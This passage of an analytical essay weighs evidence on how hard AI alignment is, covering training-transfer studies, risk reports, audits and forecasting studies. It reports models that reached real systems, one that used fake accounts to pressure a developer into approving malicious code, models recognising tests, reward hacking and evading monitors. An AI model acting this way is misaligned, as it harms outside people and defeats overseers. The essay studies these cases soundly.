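*Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, gives clearer evidence for the easier worlds. The study tested how well safety training carries over to new situations, using fictional dilemmas in which a model acting as an agent can do something harmful. Training older Claude models directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores but not their results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, by contrast, reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories of AIs behaving well.

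Giving advice is quite different from acting, so this is a substantial transfer. It would be less likely in a world where models learn only to satisfy whoever is judging them, but still possible, because a model might recognise a fictional dilemma as a test. A likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of an easy or intermediate world over a hard one seems reasonable. The failure of direct training means that a better score is very weak evidence if the developer trained the model on cases resembling the test.

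Lindsey (2026) gives a less encouraging account in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice experiment showed that one kind of training can generalise well on one test, but Lindsey's account suggests that such successes are not yet typical. Poor generalisation is roughly what a pessimist would predict. It would also be common in an easy world if developers had not yet found the right training methods, so it is only modest evidence for a hard world.

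Misbehaviour outside the intended scope of a test is harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

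Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Even the low end is hard to reconcile with the very easiest worlds, where a model does what people mean as long as nobody gives it a bad goal. But in an ordinary easy world, a model trained to win hacking contests might well break a contest's rules. Such incidents would also be common in intermediate and hard worlds, so they do little to distinguish intermediate worlds from hard ones.

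The newer models that Anthropic and the institute examined behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models noticed they were being tested. The improvement is modest evidence for an easier world only if it came from training. If the models noticed the test, people should also put less trust in other tests of the same models.

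Anthropic has also tried to find out how rare such behaviour is. In July 2026 it described three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

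That would be unsurprising in an easy world, where severe misbehaviour is rare. But it would also be unsurprising in a hard world if the models hid their intentions or were not yet capable enough to do much harm. The search was designed to find models that reached the internet, so it would not have caught, say, a model that quietly did poor work on safety research. Claude did the final review and might have missed behaviour that it tends to excuse.

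A clean record may become weaker evidence that alignment is easy. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. These findings don't directly show that alignment is hard. But if overseers can see less of how a model reasons, a clean record becomes more probable in a hard world, and its likelihood ratio moves closer to 1.

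### METR's review

The risk from misalignment can be low today even if alignment is hard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings. The company called this risk low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Part of Anthropic's argument is that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. It gives four lines of support:

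- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment
- the particular processes it used to train the current models
- its tests of those models

If these four lines of evidence were independent, they could add up to strong evidence. Four likelihood ratios of 3, for example, would multiply to 81. But a model that hides its goals well could undermine several of them at once. If one hard world in ten would look easy on all four counts, the combined likelihood ratio between easy and hard worlds can't exceed 10. Anthropic lists related limitations, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believes and that their tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

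METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

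The review was fairly brief, and METR based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by two previous models was very low, and limited capabilities were also part of the reason for thinking that risk was low.

A model that can't cause catastrophic harm won't cause it, whether alignment is easy or hard. To the extent that the risk is low for this reason, the low rating has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The rise from very low to low isn't strong evidence of a hard world either, because the risk could rise with capabilities even if alignment were fairly easy. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods are more relevant to how hard alignment is. If those methods would have produced a low rating even at a higher level of risk, the rating is weak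 evidence of how aligned the models are.

### Different readings of the same record

People who agree about all these findings can still disagree about what they mean. Suppose two funders start with the three-world probabilities and see a model pass three demanding tests. The pass rates in easy and intermediate worlds are 0.9 and 0.6, as before. One funder thinks a model in a hard world would pass each test with probability 0.3, and so lowers the probability of a hard world from 0.2 to about 0.02. The other thinks it would pass each test with probability 0.9, and so raises the probability of a hard world to about 0.31. Neither has made a mistake, but they disagree much more after seeing the same results than they did before.

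Researchers' disagreements seem to be partly of this kind. Leike treats progress on current models as relevant to the harder task, though he grants that current models are easier to check. Hubinger worries more about training on long tasks and well-hidden misalignment, so he would expect to see much of the current evidence even in a hard world.

Christiano pays more attention to what training rewards. In his November 2026 lectures, he worried that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. On this view, reward hacking in current models is an early form of the main danger. So when a model cheats on a task, Leike could see a fault that developers know how to study, while Christiano could see a tendency that will get worse as models become more capable.

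Some optimists think the behaviour of AI models so far should have changed pessimists' minds more than it has. In many older arguments, pessimists predicted that highly capable AI would pursue its goals ruthlessly, but models trained largely on human writing behave in recognisably human ways. The absence of ruthless behaviour is evidence against the pessimists' view if they expected it at today's level of ability, but hardly any evidence if they expected it only from systems far beyond human ability. Few pessimists specified in advance how models would behave at each level of ability, so both sides can now choose the interpretation of the prediction that suits them.

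People can also interpret the same incident differently. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a critic's complaint about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked this back. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not how willing they would have been to attack a system they knew was real. Evidence about what the models believed at the time would therefore be more useful than further examples of the same mistake.

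Owain Evans, who studies how training generalises, takes a position between these extremes. According to Qureshi's summary of a podcast episode with him, he sees today's helpful chatbots as a success for existing methods but thinks they are nowhere near reliable enough for AGI. In one of his tests, Claude gave a lower probability of the AI investment bubble bursting when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A user would probably never notice this bias in a single answer, but researchers can find it by changing one detail and repeating the question. A bias this small could well exist in an easy world, where developers would find and remove it. It is more worrying as an example of how much can go wrong in a model that seems perfectly helpful.

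### Observations that would separate the worlds

Martin's ten-level scale can help researchers decide what to look for, because each range of levels leads to different expectations about how models fail and which remedies work.

| Levels | What people should expect to see | Can they see it in weaker models? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Near misses caused by badly chosen goals or careless feedback; simple fixes keep working | Yes |
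| 4–5 | Models that fool human judges, but not judges with good AI help | Largely, if researchers make the judges weaker than the model |
| 6 | Models that pass every outside test, but whose internal activity shows signs of deception | Partly, if researchers plant the deception |
| 7 | Models that also learn to defeat checks on their internal activity, though people can still contain them | Only if the models are capable enough to do this |
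| 8–10 | Sudden changes that make earlier methods and experiments useless | Probably not |

The most useful observations are about what it takes to fix failures, because this differs between levels of difficulty, while failures themselves are common at most levels. Suppose researchers spend two years trying to remove a well-understood form of deception from current models, and everything they try fails. If the probability of this is 0.01 in an easy world, 0.1 in an intermediate one and 0.5 in a hard one, it would raise the probability of a hard world from 0.2 to about 0.65, and the funder would switch to pause advocacy. The failed safety test at the start of the section changed nothing, although it was seven times as probable in a hard world as in an easy one. This result matters more because it is five times as probable in a hard world as in an intermediate one.

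In its 2023 statement, Anthropic likewise said that the failure of its safety techniques would be a key sign that the problem can't be solved. It is hard to decide when a technique has failed, because a few people who share a mistaken assumption could fail for years at a solvable problem.

A remedy that works is also informative, especially if it still works in situations that researchers kept out of training. The experiment on ethical advice is a small example. A stronger experiment would apply the same training, unchanged, to several generations of increasingly capable models and check whether its effect persisted. If researchers adjusted the training each time a model failed a test, they might only be teaching the models to pass that test.

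Researchers could also measure how quickly the need for better feedback grows. For each model, they would find out how much feedback it takes to make the model reliable on the hardest tasks it can do, and whether human ratings are enough or AI-assisted ratings or information about the model's internal activity are also needed. Alignment would probably be fairly easy if slightly better feedback were enough for much more capable models, and probably hard if each step in capability required far more elaborate feedback than the last. This approach is attractive because researchers can start with weak models and look for a trend, but the trend wouldn't predict what happens after a sudden change like the one in level 8.

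Model organisms can show how often auditors miss a problem that a model hides. In one exercise, Anthropic had one team train a model with a hidden objective, which was to do whatever would earn reward from the automatic raters used in its training, even when those raters were wrong. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

This gives a rough estimate of how often audits miss a hidden objective, though it is based on only four teams. If audits miss a quarter of hidden objectives and wrongly report one in a tenth of sound models, then finding nothing is 0.9 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6 times as probable with a sound model as with one that has a hidden objective. Researchers would have to measure the false-alarm rate by auditing models without planted objectives. Anthropic has since developed tools that translate a model's internal activity into text,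 and AI auditors using them got better at finding the cause of planted misalignment.

The ratio of 3.6 compares a sound model with one that has a planted defect. It can't be used as the ratio between an easy world and a hard one, because a sound model could exist in either. A planted defect may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident, and a more capable model might hide the same defect better. Researchers could address the last problem by repeating the exercise with stronger models and equally skilled auditors, and measuring how fast the detection rate falls. They would also have to keep the audit separate from training, because a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it.

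Level 7 is harder to study on weak models because the relevant behaviour requires a model that understands its training and the checks on its internal activity well enough to defeat them. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many of the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems close to human level, and that developing convincing evidence of danger would probably require large models. This is a reason to do safety research on the most advanced systems, but it also means some of the best evidence would come from systems that might already be dangerous.

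No experiment on weaker models can rule out level 8, because level 8 assumes that the important change has not happened yet. A good theory of how models generalise might help, if it predicted when sudden changes occur and researchers could test those predictions on smaller changes in existing systems. Without such a theory, even a long run of excellent results would mostly help distinguish the easier worlds from the intermediate ones, and would barely shift estimates of how likely a sudden change is.

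## How much forecasters expect to learn

Events outside the laboratory can also change people's minds about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run two studies asking people how much particular events would change their estimates of the risk from AI. These studies come closest to measuring what information about that risk is worth.

The first study followed a tournament the institute held in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic about AI than "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. Four months of discussion did not change either group's views much.

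In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Half the participants were specialists worried about AI, whom the institute found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. The other half were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

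Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

### Changes in belief and changes in action

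The institute measures how much someone expects an event to change their belief. Let p be a forecaster's present probability of catastrophe, q the probability that the event happens, and p₁ and p₀ the probabilities of catastrophe if it does and if it doesn't. Then:

value of information = q × D(p₁, p) + (1 − q) × D(p₀, p)

D(x, p) = x × log(x ÷ p) + (1 − x) × log((1 − x) ÷ (1 − p))

D measures the distance between the new belief and the old one. It uses logarithms because the institute thinks a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The most informative event possible would show for certain whether there will be a catastrophe, and the institute reports how informative other events are as a percentage of that maximum.

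Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scale with a forecaster who puts the risk at 25%. If an event with a 20% chance happened, the forecaster's estimate would fall to 6.2%, and if it didn't, the estimate would rise to 29.7%. The probability-weighted average of the two estimates is still 25%, as it must be for anyone with consistent beliefs (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). But the estimate would move by about 7.5 percentage points on average, ignoring direction.

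With logarithms to base 10, the distance is 0.0536 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. The value of information is therefore 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127. The maximum for someone at 25% is 0.244, so the event provides about 5% of it. The event is quite strong evidence, since it is five times as probable if there will be no catastrophe as if there will be one, but it still leaves most of the uncertainty in place.

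The best crux provided about 5% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and nearly 10% for the median sceptic. The sceptic's maximum was much smaller, though, because someone who is almost sure of the answer has little left to learn. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%.

None of this takes account of what anyone would do with the information, as the decision formulas do. Suppose the forecaster at 25% is considering a safety measure that would remove a fifth of whatever risk there is. The measure also has a cost, which the forecaster counts in percentage points of risk. (The numbers for the measure are invented.)

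| Cost of the measure | Adopt it if the risk is above | Best choice without information | Value of learning whether the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% | Adopt | 0 |
| 2 points | 10% | Adopt | 0.15 points |
| 5 points | 25% | Either | 0.75 points |
| 7 points | 35% | Don't adopt | 0 |

The change in belief is the same in every row, but it has no decision value in the first and last rows because 6.2% and 29.7% are on the same side of the threshold. One sceptic in the study wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%. For someone who thinks this, even evidence that closed most of the gap between the two groups would not change the policy response.

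### The best shared crux

The disagreement between the two groups would narrow most if METR (formerly ARC Evals) or a similar evaluator concluded by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild".

The institute compared every sceptic with every concerned participant and reported the median pair, using the pseudonyms Blake and Yael:

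| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk if it happens | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The pair are 22.7 points apart now. The gap would widen to about 30.3 points if evaluators found these abilities and narrow to 19.2 if they didn't. The pair's combined estimates imply a 22% chance that evaluators will find them. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that resolving the crux should narrow the gap by 1.2 points on average, or about 5%. That figure seems to come from their logarithmic measure, since weighting the two gaps by their probabilities narrows the gap by only about 1 point.

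The expected gap also depends on whose probabilities one uses. Under Yael's, it stays at 22.7 points, because Yael can't consistently expect to become less worried on average. Under Blake's, it narrows by 1.8 points, because Blake thinks the finding is less likely. The two expect to converge only to the extent that Blake is right about this, and they would do so because Yael becomes less worried, not because both move toward each other.

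Questions about alignment itself did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. Such a solution would cut the concerned group's median estimate from 25% to 2% but leave the sceptics' median unchanged. Many sceptics doubted that AI could kill everyone within a short time, so they would learn more from progress in lethal technologies. A funder who wants to persuade sceptics might therefore spend a lot on learning how hard alignment is and persuade few of them.

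The groups also disagreed about whose judgement counts as evidence. Concerned participants would learn most if respected alignment researchers halved their own risk estimates, but the median sceptic would learn nothing from this. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters became more worried.

The 22 participants were not a random sample, and another group of the same size could easily rank many of the cruxes differently. The study also considered each crux separately, so the 5% figure is not an upper limit on what people could learn from several events together. It is also not a limit on what researchers could learn from experiments designed to measure how hard alignment is, because the participants mostly judged events that don't depend on research funding.

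### Asking better questions

The institute's second study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tested whether interviews with experts could produce more informative questions. The interviewees were 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change the estimate. They could also name events that would matter next if the first one happened. The result is a "conditional tree", in which each branch shows how much an event raises or lowers the risk.

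The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would respond to it. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular suitable AI questions from two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were about nine times as informative on average. Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

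| Question | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| *From the interviews* | |
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's assets, votes or freedom of movement (by 2030) | 3.55% |
| *From forecasting websites* | |
| Success at "superalignment", the alignment of superintelligent AI | 0.28% |
| A computer passes a demanding version of the Turing test | 0.27% |

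A ninefold improvement is impressive, but it is partly a result of the low starting point, since people on forecasting websites rarely choose questions for how informative they are about extinction. An improvement of this size could make a question much more than nine times as valuable to a funder if it made the evidence strong enough to change a decision, but it could add nothing if the evidence was still too weak to do so. The method also takes a lot of work, including more than 20 interviews and careful drafting.

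The top question also shows why these scores are a poor guide to the value of learning how hard alignment is. It combines a disaster with a failure to respond to it, so much of what forecasters would learn from the answer is about governments. The question closest to alignment difficulty asked whether, by 2070, there would still be no human-level AI that passed the best alignment tests and that experts considered aligned. Some experts found it especially informative, but the scores come from the superforecasters, who cared more about concrete harms.

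Extinction is a narrow measure of catastrophe. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, by Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Someone like him could therefore learn a lot from an event about whether people will lose control of AI, but change his estimate of extinction much less.

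### Whether a warning is good news

Forecasters disagree about whether a serious but survivable AI disaster should make people more worried or less. In the conditional trees study, experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI systems took over administrative powers, as in the table's second question, than if they didn't. Will Aldred questioned this in a comment on the online summary, *Conditional Trees* by Tegan, Jhrosenberg and colleagues (2024). Such a warning would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it could also frighten leaders and the public into acting, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. Aldred added that the most dangerous systems would probably be good at avoiding giving any warning.

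One of the researchers replied that only four to six experts had forecast each event, and that they might not expect this kind of warning to provoke much of a response. She also pointed to the earlier study, in which many of the same people had considered a different event, a disaster caused by AI and followed within three years by a larger one. After an hour's thought, the median concerned participant said this would lower the risk.

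But the same group had given the opposite answer when it spent only about ten minutes on the question. Its median estimate if the disasters happened was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the longer one. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%, and the median is almost meaningless when people disagree that much. The reversal is also a reason to distrust the quick answers to other questions.

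Part of the disagreement disappears if one separates the difficulty of alignment from the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a warning event has a 25% chance of happening. It would raise the probability of a hard world from 0.2 to 0.5, and its absence would lower it to 0.1. Suppose also that catastrophe happens only in hard worlds, with probability 0.15 if there has been a warning, because people respond, and 0.75 if there hasn't. (These numbers are invented.) The probability of catastrophe is then the same in both cases:

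- with a warning: 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075
- without a warning: 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075

This event is worth nothing on the institute's measure because it wouldn't change anyone's estimate of catastrophe, but it would make a hard world far more likely. The funder in the three-world example would switch from technical research to pause advocacy after a warning, so knowing whether one will happen is worth about 0.27 points to them. A forecaster who says that a warning would leave the risk unchanged might still learn a lot about alignment from it.

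The same ambiguity affects the best shared crux. Some concerned participants would be more worried if evaluators found that models could replicate themselves, because it would mean dangerous AI was closer. Others would be slightly reassured that evaluators had noticed in time.

### What has happened since

Most of the cruxes in the 2023 study have until 2030 to resolve, but events have already affected several of them. The table shows the median forecasts. Each forecaster answered individually, so the medians in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

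| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 18% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Evaluators find the three abilities in the best shared crux | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
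| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The first event appears to have happened. The list included the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved with AI in November 2026, though a panel still has to agree that AI supplied the key pieces before the event formally counts. The sceptics gave the event twice the probability that the concerned group did, so the people less worried about AI did not always expect less from it. Neither group thought the event would change their estimates much.

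The conditions of the second question have been partly met. Its list of power-seeking behaviour includes hacking and manipulating people, and Claude Mythos 5 did both during the UK AI Security Institute's test. But the question also requires a developer to try to disable or destroy a system after such behaviour. OpenAI decided to scrap a deceptive model before release, which comes close to meeting this condition, though deception in tests isn't necessarily power-seeking.

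The third probably hasn't happened yet. METR's October 2026 review stressed the limited capabilities of Anthropic's models, which suggests that METR had not found all three abilities in them. Much depends on what counts as avoiding shutdown. The wording leaves unclear whether a model must be able to break into secure computing clusters or only keep spare copies running on several rented cloud services, which would be far easier.

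The fourth event looks unlikely. The five researchers include Christiano and Soares, who are both still very worried. Unless one of them changes his mind, all three of the others would have to halve their estimates for the event to happen. The concerned participants predicted that if it doesn't happen, they would be more worried in 2030 than they were in 2023.

Some forecasts from the 2022 tournament have also resolved, and the superforecasters did badly on AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Longterm Wiki also reports that the specialists were about 2.5 times as accurate on AI benchmarks. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had greatly underestimated progress. Superforecasters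 had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the benchmark results that occurred.

This weakens one reason for the sceptics' low estimates, though it doesn't show that the specialists are right about catastrophe. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic gave 2450 as the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. But the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%. If AI is progressing much faster than the sceptics expected, they should probably move some of that risk into this century.

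There is less evidence on whether people change their minds as they predict. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates. Yet six of the 11 lowered their estimates during the project, and three of those six attributed this to the growing public and political response to AI. One went from 60% to 30%. People may therefore learn more from events than they expect, and learn from different events than they expect. To test this properly, the institute would have to ask the same people for new estimates as the cruxes resolve. McCaslin and colleagues propose a similar follow-up from 2030 for their own questions.

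## Research that yields progress and evidence together

A safety funder's actions would not affect most of the events in the forecasting studies. Alignment research is different because the same work produces both progress on alignment and evidence about how hard it is (joint production). For example, when Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, they also learned which kinds of training carry over to new situations.

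Joint production lets a funder spend more on finding out. In the three-world example, the funder could give up at most about 10% of the budget for the test for hard worlds, because the money achieved nothing else. Now suppose the work behind the test also makes some progress. If c is its share of the budget, and a is how much progress it makes for the same money compared with ordinary research, the funder breaks even when:

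6.09 × (1 − c) + 5.5 × a × c = 5.5

The 5.5 is the payoff of research without the test, and 6.09 is the payoff of the best plan with it.

| Progress compared with ordinary research (a) | Ceiling on spending (c) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 52% |
| 1 | 100% |

In the last row, the evidence requires no extra funding, so a funder with two equally promising research projects should pick the one whose outcome would reveal more about how hard alignment is. Funders have to choose between learning how hard the problem is and making progress on it only when the most informative work makes noticeably less progress.

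### Paying for research in stages

In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) worked out when to keep funding a project that yields both progress and evidence. The funder pays as the project goes along, receives the benefit only at the end, and can stop at any point. Each stage brings the project closer to completion and gives the funder more evidence about how large the benefit will be.

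Let μ be the benefit the funder now expects from the finished project, σ the standard deviation of that estimate, and C the expected cost of finishing. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the uncertainty follows a bell curve and shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. The funder should then continue if and only if:

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ], where Y is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

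The right-hand side is the average of Y over the cases where Y is at least μ. If finishing would cost 10, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Uncertainty about the benefit (σ) | Continue if the expected benefit is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.9 |
| 12.5 | 0 |
| 20 | −10 |

A funder who had to commit to the whole project at once would need an expected benefit of more than 10 in every row. The negative threshold makes sense because the funder would never finish a harmful project and is paying for the chance to learn at the next stage that the project is good. An alignment programme that will probably fail may therefore deserve its next grant, but not a promise of all later grants.

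How lenient a funder should be at first also depends on when the information arrives. If the early stages resolve most of the uncertainty, the funder should be very lenient. If most of it remains until the last stages, early funding has to pass almost the same test as a one-off commitment. Alignment looks more like the second case, because the hardest part may come last. Roberts and Weitzman add that a funder who can choose the order should begin with the stages that give the most information for their cost. That is a good reason to work on the hardest part of alignment early, if anyone can find a way to do it.

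The formula is a better guide to direction than to amounts. It treats the benefit as the main unknown, but in alignment the main unknowns are the cost and whether a solution exists. Roberts and Weitzman also assume that information arrives gradually, and they leave out sudden breakthroughs.

### Choosing repeatedly between options

A funder choosing between several approaches faces a "bandit problem", named after slot machines. The funder chooses repeatedly between options of unknown quality and learns about an option by trying it. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (Berry, 2025) applies this to medicine, where treating one patient also provides information for treating the next. Berry calls treating the current patient well "earning" and gaining information for later patients "learning".

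In Berry's simplest example, a doctor has four patients and two treatments, and each treatment's success rate could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%. A doctor who ignores the results as they come in can expect to cure half the patients, while one who makes the best use of them can expect to cure five in nine. Suppose the first treatment has succeeded once and failed once. Both treatments now give the third patient a 50% chance, but the doctor should use the untried one because the doctor will learn more from the result. The fourth patient's chance is then 58% on average, compared with 55% if the third patient gets the first treatment.

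With 100 patients, the expected success rate rises to 65%. A doctor who knew the better treatment from the start could expect 67%. Learning while treating patients captures a third of the value of perfect information with four patients and about 90% with a hundred. A separate study beforehand would add little for a doctor with a hundred patients but a lot for one with four. Alignment researchers may be closer to the doctor with four patients if only a few generations of models remain before the decisions that matter.

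A medical result arrives with every patient, but a research programme may produce nothing for years. Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analyse a choice between a safe option that pays s and a risky one that pays nothing until a breakthrough. If the risky option is good, it pays g on average from then on, and if it is bad, the breakthrough never comes. A chooser who cared only about the immediate payoff would give up once the probability that the option is good fell below s ÷ g. A chooser who also values the information should continue until the probability falls to:

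p* = k × s ÷ [(k + 1) × (g − s) + k × s]

Here k is the discount rate divided by the rate at which breakthroughs arrive if the option is good. Suppose the option has an 80% chance of being good, and a good option yields twice as much as the safe one and takes two years on average to produce a breakthrough. The short-sighted chooser gives up when the chance that the option is good has fallen to 50%, after 2.8 years without success. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the patient chooser continues until the chance falls to 8%, after 7.6 years. If the discount rate is 50% a year, perhaps because there may soon be no use for the answer, the chooser should stop at 33%, after 4.2 years.

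### What a failed attempt shows

The chooser gives up eventually because each failure is evidence against success. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is insoluble, and each unit of effort has a 50% chance of success if a solution exists. After n failed units:

P(insoluble) = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ)

This gives 0.33 after one failure, 0.50 after two and 0.67 after three. If insoluble cases are the hard worlds of the three-world example, the funder would move from research to pause advocacy after the second failure. (The switch comes at 0.41 if the other worlds keep their original ratio, and at 0.46 if failure has also ruled out an easy world.)

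The 50% matters a great deal. A commenter on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* imagined an engineer who sees a 25% chance that a bridge can be built under harsh constraints, and who would lower this to less than 10% after a certain amount of work without success. That update is right only if the work would have had more than a two-thirds chance of finding a design, assuming one exists. Anyone who treats a failure as informative makes a similar claim, even if they don't state the number.

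Nobody has a good number for alignment. Cotton-Barratt suggests how to update when even the scale of a problem is unknown, which is to rule out every level of difficulty that past effort would have overcome and keep the proportions of the rest. Take the earlier range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold step equally likely, and add a 20% chance that no amount of work is enough:

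| Researcher-years spent without success | Probability that alignment is insoluble | Chance that doubling the total solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 0.43 | 17% |
| 500,000 | 0.71 | 29% |

On this model, a small field's early failures are weak evidence that the problem is insoluble, since ten times as much fruitless work raises that probability only from 0.20 to 0.27. The next doubling of work even becomes more likely to succeed as failures accumulate, because fewer doublings remain in which a solution could lie. But each doubling takes twice as much work as the last.

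Both calculations assume that the effort was well directed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an approach rests on a mistake and would never work, even if a solution exists. The table compares researchers who know their approach is sound, researchers who stay with one doubtful approach, and researchers who start a new doubtful approach for each unit. In the last case, each approach's chance of resting on a mistake is independent of the others.

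| Failed units | Sound approach | Same doubtful approach | New doubtful approach each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

If people keep trying one doubtful approach, no number of failures will raise the probability that the problem is insoluble above a third, so the funder would never switch. Failures across different approaches are much better evidence. Real alignment research probably falls somewhere between the last two columns, because its approaches differ but share some assumptions.

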